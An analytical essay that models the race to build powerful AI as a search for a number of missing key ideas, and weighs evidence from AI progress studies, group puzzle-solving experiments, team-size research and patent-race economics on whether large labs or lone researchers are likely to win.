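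Individual advances since the transformer have been smaller. For the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The data improved through larger scrapes of the web and better filtering, which is the sort of gradual work Hanson has in mind. However, their models were small, and they warn that careful filtering may matter less for large ones.

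Steady long-run progress in AI doesn't necessarily support Hanson's view, because it can come from one old idea as well as from many small steps. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, find that many measures of AI progress, including patents, publications and benchmark results, have grown at roughly constant exponential rates over long periods. But Gundlach and colleagues show how a single design can produce this kind of growth. They describe a series of ever larger models that share the same design and differ only in the amount of computing power. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

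None of these studies measures how hard an idea was to find. The better balance between model size and data corrected a mistake in an earlier published rule. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that the mistake lasted for years partly because exposing it took many expensive training runs. That makes the correction a poor example of an idea a clever outsider might have found first.

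Byrnes also separates five kinds of advance: better learning algorithms, methods for handling longer texts, optimisations for particular hardware, better data, and changes that can't be measured as gains in efficiency, such as training models to reason at length before they answer. He thinks the first kind, excluding the transformer itself and the corrected rule, has improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. But a count based on efficiency would miss reasoning, which may have been the most important advance of recent years. There have been hundreds of ideas if an optimisation for each new chip counts as one, but only a few in a decade if an idea must be as large as the transformer or reasoning.

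### Advances that come in bursts

In the model, the time already spent waiting for an idea does not help predict how much longer the wait will last. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested a similar assumption with 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks. The tasks came from nine sources, ranging from the search for superconductors to Formula 1 racing, and included 385 AI tasks with 10,439 algorithms. For each task, Yin and Wang counted the attempts between one record and the next.

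In all nine datasets, the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one usually took, as in the MIT notes' example of the broken-down bus. The number of records also varied far more between tasks than it would in a Poisson process. Its variance grew roughly as the square of the average, whereas in a Poisson process the variance equals the average.

Yin and Wang explain the bursts with a model in which people sometimes try a completely new solution, but otherwise improve the best existing one, one component at a time. After each success, they move to a fresh component, which is easier to improve, so one record tends to lead to others.

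If key ideas cluster like this, counting them individually exaggerates the larger team's advantage. Suppose ten ideas come in two bursts of five, and the team that finds the first idea in a burst soon finds the other four. The race is then close to one that requires only two ideas, and a team twice as large as its rival wins about 74% of the time, compared with 93.5% if the ten ideas were found separately.

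Part of the pattern may arise simply because some tasks are harder than others, though, and a hard task has long waits both before and after any given moment. Difficulty that all competitors share doesn't change each competitor's odds of winning. Most records are also small improvements to a score, so the data are better evidence against the constant rate than for any particular value of k.

### What AI still lacks

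Another way to estimate k is to list the abilities that today's systems lack. Such lists commonly include planning over long tasks, original thought, learning on the job, learning from few examples, generalising to new situations, and reliability, though some entries have quickly become outdated.

AI systems can now do some long-range planning. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. No single famous discovery made this possible, which suggests that AI can gain a missing ability without anyone finding a key idea.

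Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, emphasises original thought. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), he proposed an "Einstein test" in February 2026. An AI would receive only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and would have to work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so they can do some original work. But people had already posed those questions. Einstein also had to see which questions were worth asking, and the proofs don't show whether AI can do that.

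Learning on the job looks like a harder gap to close. Patel (2025) notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies pay for specially built environments that train models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this approach would soon be obsolete if the companies were close to an AI that learned as people do.

Learning from few examples may be missing too. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), Patel doubted that models had become much better at this over the previous few years, and thought that companies had mostly given them more and better data. But this ability may not be necessary. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines ways a shortage of data could stop AI progress from accelerating, and concludes that a shortage would probably only slow progress down. If so, a more efficient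 way of learning would be valuable but would not count towards k.

Generalisation and reliability remain imperfect, but they describe how well a system performs, and improving them might take one idea, several, or just a lot of testing. Counting the items on the list doesn't give k, because the items are abilities and k is the number of ideas. One new learning algorithm might let a system learn on the job, learn from fewer examples and generalise better, which is roughly what Byrnes expects. Six missing abilities could therefore require only one new idea, or twenty if each ability needs several, but the way planning improved makes the lower numbers more plausible.

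### If no idea is missing

Perhaps no further discoveries are needed. In October 2026 Hassabis expected general AI in two to three years, after saying three to five earlier in the year, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he had named computing power as the biggest bottleneck.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses the possibility that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. If nobody has found it, only a few steps may remain, perhaps one. If deep learning is already that algorithm, the remaining work is mostly building enough hardware. AI Impacts doubts that a single discovery will cause a sudden jump, because it had verified only about five technological advances that were each worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The rarity of such advances doesn't count against the view that only hardware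 is missing.

When k is zero, no ideas are missing, so the deadline formula gives every team a 100% chance of immediate success. That is clearly wrong for a lone researcher who can't afford to train a large model. The formula is of little use in this case, because money, computing power and engineering decide the race. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which a better algorithm improves an AI only if there is enough computing power to exploit it. A team could then have every idea it needs and still have to wait for its data centres.

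Engineering can also involve discovery. Patel and Han say that much research on model design has gone into removing obstacles to larger training runs, such as unstable training or a lack of memory. If removing each obstacle takes an unpredictable search, each solution counts as a key idea, and k may be large after all. If a company can remove the obstacles on schedule by assigning enough people, luck hardly matters and the company with the most resources will usually finish first. Large organisations do well in both cases. A lone researcher has the best chance if exactly one idea is missing and the finished system is cheap to train.

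### Averaging over k

Nobody can determine k from this evidence, but we can still make a rough estimate of a team's odds by working out its chance of winning for each plausible value of k, then averaging those chances according to how likely each value is.

Suppose k is equally likely to be one or ten. A team twice as large as its rival wins 66.7% of the time if k is one and 93.5% if it is ten, so its overall chance is about 80%. Averaging k first gives 5.5, and the larger team would win a race for five or six ideas about 87% of the time. This overstates its chance because each extra idea helps it less than the one before.

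The table shows how different beliefs about k affect this race and the race between a team of ten and a loner.

| Belief about k | Chance that a team twice as large finishes first | Odds in favour of a team of ten against a loner |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3, equally likely | 73% | 24 to 1 |
| 1 or 10, equally likely | 80% | 21 to 1 |
| 10% chance of 1, 90% chance of 10 | 91% | 109 to 1 |
| Certainly 10 | 93.5% | 600,000 to 1 |

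The first row probably fits the evidence best, because the efficiency studies found few large ideas and the lists of missing abilities overlap considerably. It leaves out the possibility that k is zero. Accounting for that possibility would require a separate estimate of who would win a race decided by money and computing power, added to the average with its own weight.

Uncertainty about k, the number of missing ideas, matters far more to a lone researcher than to a team half the size of its rival. Someone who is certain that ten ideas are missing gives her about one chance in 600,000. If they instead allow a 10% chance that only one is missing, her chance rises to about one in 110, nearly all of it from the case where one is missing. She has a realistic chance only if one idea is missing, or at most two, so it makes almost no difference to her whether the number is ten or fifty.

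## Do ideas add up inside a team?

The odds so far are based on the assumptions that ten researchers find ideas ten times as fast as one and that each can use a colleague's idea immediately. In practice, researchers lose time to meetings, misunderstandings and each other's mistakes. A team's *effective size* is the number of researchers who, if they pooled their work perfectly, would find ideas as fast as the real team does. A team of ten might have an effective size of eight or three, and its odds would be very different in each case.

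Psychologists have measured something close to effective size in small groups solving puzzles. Other researchers have compared the papers and patents of large teams with those of small ones, which is more realistic but harder to interpret.

### Shaw's puzzles

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to students in a social psychology class. Twenty-one worked alone and the others worked in five groups of four. In the first puzzle, three couples have to cross a river in a boat that holds three people. Only the husbands can row, and no husband will let his wife be with another man unless he is there too. The second is a similar puzzle about missionaries and cannibals. The third is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver must move a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

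Individuals solved 5 of the 63 puzzles they attempted, and groups solved 8 of 15. Shaw thought groups did better because their members rejected each other's wrong suggestions.

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, asked whether groups might do better simply because they contain more people. If one person solves a puzzle with probability p, the chance that at least one of r people solves it is

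1 − (1 − p)^r

This treats the group like people working separately, as in the earlier comparison of a team with ten loners. Lorge and Solomon then supposed that a puzzle has s equally hard stages, and that a group gets through a stage if any of its members can. Someone who solves the whole puzzle with probability p gets through each stage with probability p^(1/s), so the group's chance is

[1 − (1 − p^(1/s))^r]^s

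This is the specific-ideas model with a time limit and equally hard ideas, where each stage is an idea.

Suppose one person in twenty can solve a puzzle alone, however many stages it has. A group of four solves it 19% of the time if it has one stage, 41% if it has two, 81% if it has five and 96% if it has ten. With ten stages, each person gets through any particular stage 74% of the time, so people fail at different stages and a colleague can usually help them past the one where they are stuck.

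The table compares both formulas with Shaw's results.

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Prediction for groups, one stage | Prediction for groups, two stages | Groups that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 3 of 21 | 46% | 72% | 3 of 5 |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 0% | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 | 33% | 60% | 2 of 5 |

On the first and third puzzles, the groups did slightly better than the one-stage formula predicts but worse than the two-stage formula predicts. Lorge and Solomon estimated 1.6 stages for the first puzzle and 1.5 for the third, and rounded both to two. Their formula, however, gives about 1.5 and 1.2, so neither puzzle is good evidence for a second stage.

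The missionaries puzzle is better evidence, even though the formulas seem to fail on it. No individual solved it, but that could be bad luck. If the puzzle has one stage, each individual would need about a 20% chance of solving it for groups to succeed 60% of the time, and all 21 individuals would then fail less than 1% of the time. If it has three stages, each would need only a 5% chance, and all 21 would fail a third of the time.

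On Shaw's first puzzle, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, but none of the five groups did. Pooling what members knew could explain this by itself. A random group of four would include someone who knew the right first move 85% of the time, so all five groups would start correctly in nearly half of such experiments.

Five groups is a small sample, and the groups differed a lot. Two solved all three puzzles and two solved none. Everyone did the puzzles in the same order, so the successful groups may have learned something from the first puzzle that helped with the others. Shaw's results are compatible with pooling, but they can't show how well it works.

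### The cost of a conversation

*Models for the Classification of Problems and the Prediction of Group Problem-Solving* (Davis, 1961), a thesis supervised by the psychologist Frank Restle, reports a larger experiment. Between 163 and 178 students worked alone on each of three word puzzles, and 22 groups of four worked on the same puzzles together. The members of each group had not worked together before and had 12 minutes per puzzle.

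Davis assumed that a puzzle has k stages and that the time to complete each is exponentially distributed, as in the basic model of a team looking for k ideas. He estimated k from how much the solution times varied, since they vary less, relative to their average, when a puzzle has more stages. After he subtracted reading time, his estimates for the three puzzles were 1.3, 3.0 and 5.0 stages, compared with the one, two or three, and three or four he had expected. The predicted curves fitted the individuals' solution times on all three puzzles.

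The groups did better than individuals but worse than pooling predicts.

| Estimated stages | Individuals who solved it | Chance that at least one of four separate people solves it | Groups that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 75% | over 99% | 95% |
| 3.0 | 50% | 94% | 77% |
| 5.0 | 44% | 90% | 77% |

Over the whole 12 minutes, mathematically pooled individuals did significantly better than the real groups on two of the three puzzles. Lorge and Solomon's staged formula overestimates the real groups' performance even more. With three and five stages, it predicts that over 99% of groups would solve the two harder puzzles.

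Davis's explanation was that people on the wrong track talk as much as everyone else. Until someone solves the puzzle, nobody knows whose suggestions are worth following, so the group "pools both wheat and chaff". If only two of the four members are making progress, they get half of the group's time, so together they find stages as fast as one person working alone. In general, if A members of a group of four are making progress, the group's effective size is A²/4. That is 4 if all of them are, 2.25 if three are, 1 if two are and 0.25 if one is.

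This model fitted the groups' solution times on all three puzzles, although with only 22 groups, a moderately wrong model would probably have fitted too. In the model, a group needs the same number of stages as an individual, and any useful member can supply any stage, but the group completes stages at a lower rate than it would if it pooled perfectly. If Davis is right, his groups pooled their ideas but behaved like smaller groups that pooled perfectly.

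Other experiments from that period had similar results. Davis describes a 1940 study by Husband in which pairs never saved more than a third of the time that individuals needed, so two people worked at most 1.5 times as fast as one. Hoppe (1962), in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, gave pairs and groups of three a puzzle whose solvers had to overcome several mistaken beliefs and then put together what they had learned. The pairs did much worse than pooling predicts, apparently because one member tended to dominate, regardless of skill at the puzzle. Groups of three solved it about as often as predicted, but they were worse than predicted at putting the pieces together, a step that the pooling model takes for granted. Hoppe found no sign that discussion made groups do better than pooling predicts.

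These experiments may understate how well research teams pool their ideas. Davis's groups had only one conversation, and a wrong suggestion took up everyone's time. Researchers can work separately for a month and then meet for an hour, so a colleague who pursues a wrong idea takes up much less of the others' time. They can also learn over the years whose suggestions are worth following.

On the other hand, the right answer to a puzzle is usually obvious once someone says it, but a key idea in AI may not be, as the transformer's gradual acceptance showed. A team can't use an idea that its members don't recognise. Davis thought groups had an advantage in recognising the right answer. They were slower than the fastest of four people working separately, but they agreed on one answer, which was usually right. Four people working separately might produce several answers, and outside an experiment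 no one can check them against a known solution.

### Inventors, alone and together

Patents offer a more realistic test, because inventors work for years on problems whose answers nobody knows. Singh and Fleming (2010) argue in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* that collaboration makes very poor inventions less likely, because colleagues reject more bad ideas. They argue that it also makes breakthroughs more likely, because colleagues have more ideas to combine. The pooling model describes only the second effect.

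In *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021) challenge the conclusion that teamwork is always better. They agree that earlier studies consistently found lone inventors much less likely to make breakthroughs, but they distinguish inventions that people can divide into separate parts from those they can't. On indivisible inventions, lone inventors who had previously collaborated could outperform teams.

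That exception affects the model when the important advance is a single design in which every part depends on the others. One person may then have to conceive the whole design, which counts as one key idea however many parts it has. Pooling gives no extra advantage when only one idea is missing. Past collaboration might help because a lone inventor can use what former colleagues taught her without dividing the work with them.

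### Do large teams only refine?

A large team might find plenty of ideas but few of the important ones. The best-known evidence for this is the preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), which covers more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published the paper in 2019.

Wu and colleagues measured how far each work displaced the ones it built on. For a paper, they looked at later papers that cite it, or cite any of the works in its reference list. Write F for the number that cite only the paper, B for the number that cite both the paper and its references, and R for the number that cite only its references. The *disruption index* is then

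(F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score ranges from −1 to 1. A paper scores highly if later researchers cite it without also citing its sources. A paper that researchers nearly always cite together with its sources has a negative score, which Wu and colleagues take to mean that it developed existing ideas. One of their examples is the experiment that first produced a Bose–Einstein condensate in sodium gas. It earned a Nobel Prize, but it confirmed a possibility others had already proposed.

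Wu and colleagues found that papers became steadily less disruptive as teams grew. A solo author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper among the most-cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one among the most disruptive 5%. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract citations. About two thirds of the decline in disruption remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject.

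The pattern held in 90% of disciplines. The only consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computer technology, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the database left out conference papers. AI is one of these fields, so the evidence is weakest for the field most relevant here.

### The dispute over the disruption index

Other researchers doubt that the index measures disruption at all. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) point out in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that reference lists have become much longer, with the average article in *Nature* going from 7 references in 1970 to 51 in 2020. A longer list brings in more papers that cite only the references, so R grows and the index shrinks towards zero. Teams have grown over the same period, which could make large teams look less disruptive than they are. In an analysis of 7.8 million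 articles, Petersen and colleagues found that team size had a very small effect, which became positive at eight or more authors.

Wu and two colleagues replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). Petersen's team had counted citations for only five years after publication. Using the same statistical model, Lin, Li and Wu found that team size had a positive effect on disruption over five years but a negative one over ten years or more. They argue that small teams' important papers often take a decade to gain recognition.

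Huang and Xie (2026) reopened the argument in October with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They studied 47 million papers and found that larger teams cite more works, even within the same decade. They then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. After this change, disruption rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or thirty.

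Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. The average score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the index on papers that had won Nobel Prizes and other recognition. When a recognised paper was paired with an ordinary one, the new index ranked the recognised paper higher 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the award. The old index did so 26% to 79% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

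This test is less decisive than it looks because the new index may measure fame as well as disruption. A paper scores high if it is cited far more than the works it cites, and prizewinning papers usually are. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026), a reply from the same month, similarly objects that the index classifies some papers as disruptive when they developed existing ideas. It also reports that larger teams still produce more strongly developmental work when reference lists are equally long.

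The dispute is not settled, but most of it makes little difference to the race. Both sides compare individual papers, whereas the model depends on the number of key ideas per researcher. In Wu and colleagues' data, a team of ten was 50% more likely than a solo author to write a highly cited paper. If each solo paper took as long as the team's, ten people working alone could write ten papers in that time and would produce nearly seven times as many highly cited ones. But scientists often belong to several teams at once and may spend only a few weeks on each joint paper, so the number of authors is a poor measure of how much work a paper took.

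A paper's authors can also use ideas from people who aren't listed on it. Three people in a laboratory of a thousand can write a paper that draws on unpublished results from everyone else there. If small teams really are better at disruptive work, a large laboratory can set up many of them and still give each one a thousand colleagues to learn from, which a small company with only one team can't do.

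Prizes and citations still suggest that large collaborations are no obstacle to important work. Huang and Xie found that Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades. *The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential* (2025) examined 40 years of research and found that impact peaked at teams of 31 to 100 people. Neither result shows that adding people causes success, because good projects attract collaborators and money, and some discoveries need equipment that only a large group can run.

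### Building on what others have made

Experiments on *cumulative culture* come closer to the pooling assumption. They study how people improve on one another's inventions until they have something none of them could have made alone.

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, asked people to build virtual objects, with software agents as some of their companions. Groups made more complex objects than any isolated individual could make in the same time, as the model predicts for a project that needs several ideas. Groups did best when learning from others was easy and the population was large but only partly connected, so that not everyone saw everyone else's work.

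A fully connected group may do worse because everyone copies the same early success and stops exploring alternatives. The basic model leaves out this possible drawback of pooling, since it assumes that shared ideas never discourage anyone from looking elsewhere. Such copying resembles the "groupthink" that Carmack complains about among the large laboratories.

Having more people to learn from also helped in an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues, described in the review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*. Participants learned difficult tasks, such as tying complex knots, from the previous group and then passed on what they knew. Performance improved far more over the generations when participants could watch five people than when they could watch only one.

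But Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found that the distance paper planes flew increased most over the generations in the smaller populations. Another review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, concludes that cumulative improvement in experiments has been more likely in larger or partly connected groups, so the paper planes may be an exception.

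Paper planes may be an exception because a plane flies well only if its wings, nose and folds suit each other. Someone learning a knot can add one more step to those they already know, but combining the best wings from one plane with the best nose from another may produce a bad plane. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found a similar effect in mathematical models. Population size mattered much less under Herbert Simon's definition of complexity, in which the parts of a system affect one another in complicated ways.

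Improvements to AI can partly add up. Those that Gundlach and colleagues tested in language models worked together, but their gains overlapped, so combining them helped less than the separate gains suggested.

### Putting the costs into the model

In software engineering, the standard warning about team size is *Brooks's law*, from a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who had managed a huge software project at IBM. The law is that adding people to a late project makes it later. This happens because newcomers need training from the people who already know the work, and because the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team, from 45 in a team of ten to 4,950 in a team of a hundred.

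Adding people doesn't speed up some work much, even if they don't need to communicate. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group as Grace's summary of Bostrom, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Ten people would find it only slightly sooner than one, because they all have to take the same short steps. The model assumes that discovery depends mostly on luck, so ten people find an idea ten times as fast as one. That assumption is least plausible for routine engineering.

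To account for these losses, replace the number of researchers with the team's effective size, M. The team then finds the next idea before a lone researcher with probability M/(M + 1), and the rest of the calculation stays the same. Suppose effective size is the square root of headcount. A team of ten then has an effective size of √10, or about 3.2, and beats a lone researcher 76% of the time if one idea is missing and 96% if five are.

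The square root is close to the worst laboratory results, though it isn't an established law. Husband's pairs were worth at most 1.5 people. If every doubling of a team multiplied its effective size by 1.5, a team of ten would be worth 3.8 people. The table gives the odds for several effective sizes.

| Effective size of a team of ten | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no losses) | 10 to 1 | 42 to 1 | 152 to 1 | 1,750 to 1 |
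| 5 | 5 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 111 to 1 |
| 3.2 (the square root) | 3.2 to 1 | 5.9 to 1 | 9.7 to 1 | 23 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |

The losses greatly reduce the odds, especially when many ideas are missing, but every row still rises from left to right. With a short deadline, a team of ten that pools its ideas perfectly is up to 10⁵, or 100,000, times as likely as one person to find five ideas. If overheads cut the team's effective size to √10, it is at most (√10)⁵, or about 316, times as likely. Overheads reduce the effective team size, which is the base of this power, but they don't change the exponent k, the number of missing ideas.

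Overheads don't change the odds if they take the same share of every team's time. If a team of ten and a team of five both lose half their time to meetings, the larger one is still twice as fast. A larger team loses some of its advantage if its share is higher. Under the square-root rule, a laboratory of 1,000 is worth about 32 people. Against a team of ten with no overheads, it wins 76% of the time when one idea is missing and 96% when five are, the same odds as a team of ten has against a lone researcher under that rule. The small team would be the favourite only if the laboratory wasted more than 99% of its researchers' time.

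A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* gave a much more pessimistic estimate. Using lists of important discoveries, he calculated that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. On these figures, the overall rate of discovery stayed about the same, which he blamed on poor organisation. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one said each of his experiments on graphene had to be far more complicated than the last. If they are right, ideas have become harder to find for everyone, which doesn't affect the odds between competitors. The totals fit both explanations, so they are weak evidence that large teams are inefficient.

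Brooks's law describes a more extreme case, in which extra people make the team slower. Suppose each colleague takes up 1% of everyone's time. A team of 20 then has an effective size of 16, and a team of 50 has an effective size of about 25, which is close to the maximum. A team of 90 has an effective size of only 10. The team of 20 would beat the team of 90 62% of the time if one idea were needed and 78% of the time if five were. Each additional idea needed helps the team with the larger effective size, even if it has fewer people.

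A laboratory can avoid this by dividing its staff into groups, so that most people never need to talk to each other. But if the groups stop sharing ideas, the laboratory can lose more than it gains from the time saved. Suppose a laboratory of 100 splits into ten separate groups of ten and competes with an outside team of ten. All eleven are equally strong, so the laboratory's odds of finishing first are 10 to 1 however many ideas are missing. If it keeps everyone in one pool and loses half their time to meetings, its odds are 5 to 1 with one idea missing, 12.5 to 1 with two and 111 to 1 with five. In this example, the single pool gives the laboratory better odds whenever two or more ideas are missing.

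## Do ideas stay inside the team?

A large laboratory gains from pooling its researchers' ideas only while its rivals can't use them. Once an idea is public, no team needs to find it. If m of the k key ideas are public before the race begins, the teams need to find only the other k − m.

The table takes a project that needs five ideas and gives the smaller side's chance of finishing first.

| Ideas already public | Ideas still missing | One person against ten | A team against one twice its size |
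|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.057% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.19% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.65% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.3% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 9.1% | 33.3% |

Each idea that becomes public multiplies the loner's chance by between three and four. With four of the five public, her chance is about 160 times as high as when she had to find all five. The team half the size of its rival gains much less, because it already had a reasonable chance.

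Publishing during the race also gives away a lead. Suppose the team of ten finds the first of the five ideas. If it keeps the idea secret, the loner's chance falls to 0.027%. If it publishes, both sides need four more ideas, and her chance is 0.19%, seven times as high.

Bostrom makes the same argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A group's odds of winning rise faster than its size if every group has to make all the discoveries itself, but only roughly in proportion to its size if the winner just adds "a single final insight" to a shared stock of ideas. In a footnote, he sets out the specific-ideas model with a deadline, which he calls too simple to be realistic.

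### When only one side shares

Suppose two equal teams need five ideas, each of which builds on the one before, and each team finds one a year on average. If both teams keep their ideas secret, each wins half the time, and the winner takes 3.8 years on average. If both publish as they go, the odds are the same but the average falls to 2.5 years. If only one publishes, the other can use its rival's ideas as well as its own, and wins 75% of the time. A team that cares only about winning should therefore keep its ideas secret whatever its rival does, even though both would finish sooner if they shared.

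Reading others' work also helps a secretive laboratory of 1,000 researchers that faces 9,000 who pool everything. With five ideas missing, its chance of building the system first is 0.09% if it ignores what the others publish and 11% if it reads all of it. The 11% is barely more than its 10% share of the researchers. The laboratory can keep up with the field, but the field moves too fast for it to build a lead. This fits Hanson's view that no single project gets far ahead of everyone else.

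### How long a secret lasts

Most ideas stay secret for a while and then become public. Suppose a team of ten and a researcher working alone race to find two ideas, the second of which builds on the first. The team finds one idea a year on average. The lone researcher learns the team's first idea after a delay, while the team never learns hers.

| Delay before the loner learns the team's first idea | Loner's chance of finishing first |
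|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 4 months | 7.5% |
| 1 year | 4.8% |
| 3 years | 2.6% |
| She never learns it | 2.3% |

How well secrecy protects the team depends on how long it lasts compared with the usual wait between ideas. Here, three years of secrecy protect the team almost as well as permanent secrecy, because the team has usually found the second idea by then. If the team found only one idea a decade, three years would protect it about as much as four months do in the table.

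### Leaders who speed up and followers who quit

All these odds depend on everyone continuing to work at the same rate. Real teams can respond when they see a rival pull ahead, and economists have studied how firms do this in patent races.

In Grossman and Shapiro's model, two equally able firms race to complete two equally hard stages, and each can see the other's progress. The leader works harder than the follower because its next success wins the whole prize, while the follower's next success only draws it level. If the follower catches up, both speed up. In most of their simulations, a firm increased its spending when it took the lead, and its rival cut spending or quit.

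If two equal firms work at fixed rates, the first to find one of the two ideas wins 75% of the time. If it works twice as hard as its rival while ahead, it wins 83% of the time, and if the rival quits, it is certain to win. These changes in effort make the first idea more decisive, so the race becomes more like a race for a single idea.

Surprisingly, the weaker side can benefit when whichever side is ahead works harder. If one person races ten others to find two ideas, and everyone works at a fixed rate, her chance of winning is 2.3%. If whichever side is ahead doubles its effort, her chance rises to 2.6%. This is because about two thirds of her wins at fixed rates start with a lucky first discovery, and doubling her effort after that discovery makes her more likely to win.

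*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when the firm that is behind in a patent race drops out. In the paper's first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, and the prize is too small to cover the costs of two firms working until one succeeds. A firm that starts even slightly earlier always has more experience, so its rival drops out immediately. Fudenberg and colleagues argue that followers "must have some hope of becoming the favorite" to stay in, even though the rival might still have won by luck.

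A follower can still hope to win if it can leapfrog the leader. This can happen when the research has two stages, because a less experienced firm may complete the first stage before its rival does. It can also happen when firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay. In a model with such a delay, firms that are level work as hard as they can. A firm one step behind may gamble on catching up before the leader notices, if the finish is not too far off, but a firm two steps behind quits. As the delay shrinks towards zero, even a one-step lead ends the race. A race can therefore stay open when firms hide their progress, although keeping ideas secret helps whoever is ahead.

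These firms are equally able, so the rule about favourites is only a rough guide for unequal teams, but it is discouraging for small ones. In a race for five ideas, a team half the size of its rival is still the underdog when it is ahead by two ideas to none, and so is a lone researcher who is ahead of a team of ten by four to none. If research is expensive and only the winner earns anything, small teams may never enter, and the fixed-rate odds then overstate their chances. The rule is less relevant to AI companies, which can sell their systems without being first.

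People also seem to give up less readily than the theory predicts. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people play 470 two-player races to 16 points. In each round, a player could buy zero, one or two points, and the second point cost three times as much as the first. If both players bought something, each got a bonus point, to represent knowledge spilling over between firms. Some races started level, and in others one player started two or four points ahead.

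Players with a head start won about 95% of the time. If points had arrived at random, at the same fixed rate for each player, those with a head start would have won between 64% and 89% of the time, depending on the size of the lead and the distance to the finish. Most of this difference is probably due to the lack of luck in the experiment, where players always received the points they bought.

The experiment is more useful as evidence about effort. Tied players bought about 1.7 points per round, leaders 1.5 and followers 0.9, which is the order the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that followers two points behind will quit, and they bought the maximum 61% of the time. If research teams also keep trying when they are far behind, fixed rates may be a better approximation than the theory suggests.

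Players also bought more after a round with a spillover, and Kassab and Xie conclude that spillovers encourage investment. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a spillover occurred only when both players had just invested, and people who invest in one round may be more likely to invest in the next. The bonus was also the same for both players, so it left the gap between them unchanged, whereas a leaked idea helps only those who don't already have it.

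### Why a firm might reveal an idea

A leader may sell a follower a licence to its idea, and Grossman and Shapiro work out when both would profit. The licence saves the follower from repeating the leader's research, but it also puts the two firms level, which is when they compete hardest. Licensing is more attractive when the prize is small and extra speed is expensive. If the first powerful AI is worth an enormous amount, this is a reason to expect its builders to license few of their key ideas. When two equal firms are racing and the leader has one more idea to find, a licence cuts the leader's chance of winning from 75% to 50%. If a team of ten has found the first of two ideas, licensing it to a lone researcher raises that researcher's chance of winning from 0.8% to 9.1%.

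A firm may also publish to claim credit, depending on when it succeeds. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that don't know whether the first of two stages is possible. A firm that solves it early announces the solution and collects a reward, because its rival isn't close to giving up and might solve it too. A firm that solves it late stays silent, because its rival has worked for a long time without success and will soon conclude that the stage is impossible. If both firms solve each stage at the same fixed rate, announcing cuts the successful firm's chance of winning the second stage from 75% to 50%. Silence keeps it at 75%, or raises it to 100% if the rival leaves.

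Followers, too, have reasons to hide their progress. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Chasing Contests*, study a leader who has one of the two breakthroughs needed and tends to put off work, and a chaser who has neither. If the contest organiser announces the chaser's first breakthrough, the leader gets to work sooner. If the organiser keeps it hidden, the chaser never gives up earlier than she otherwise would, and sometimes carries on longer.

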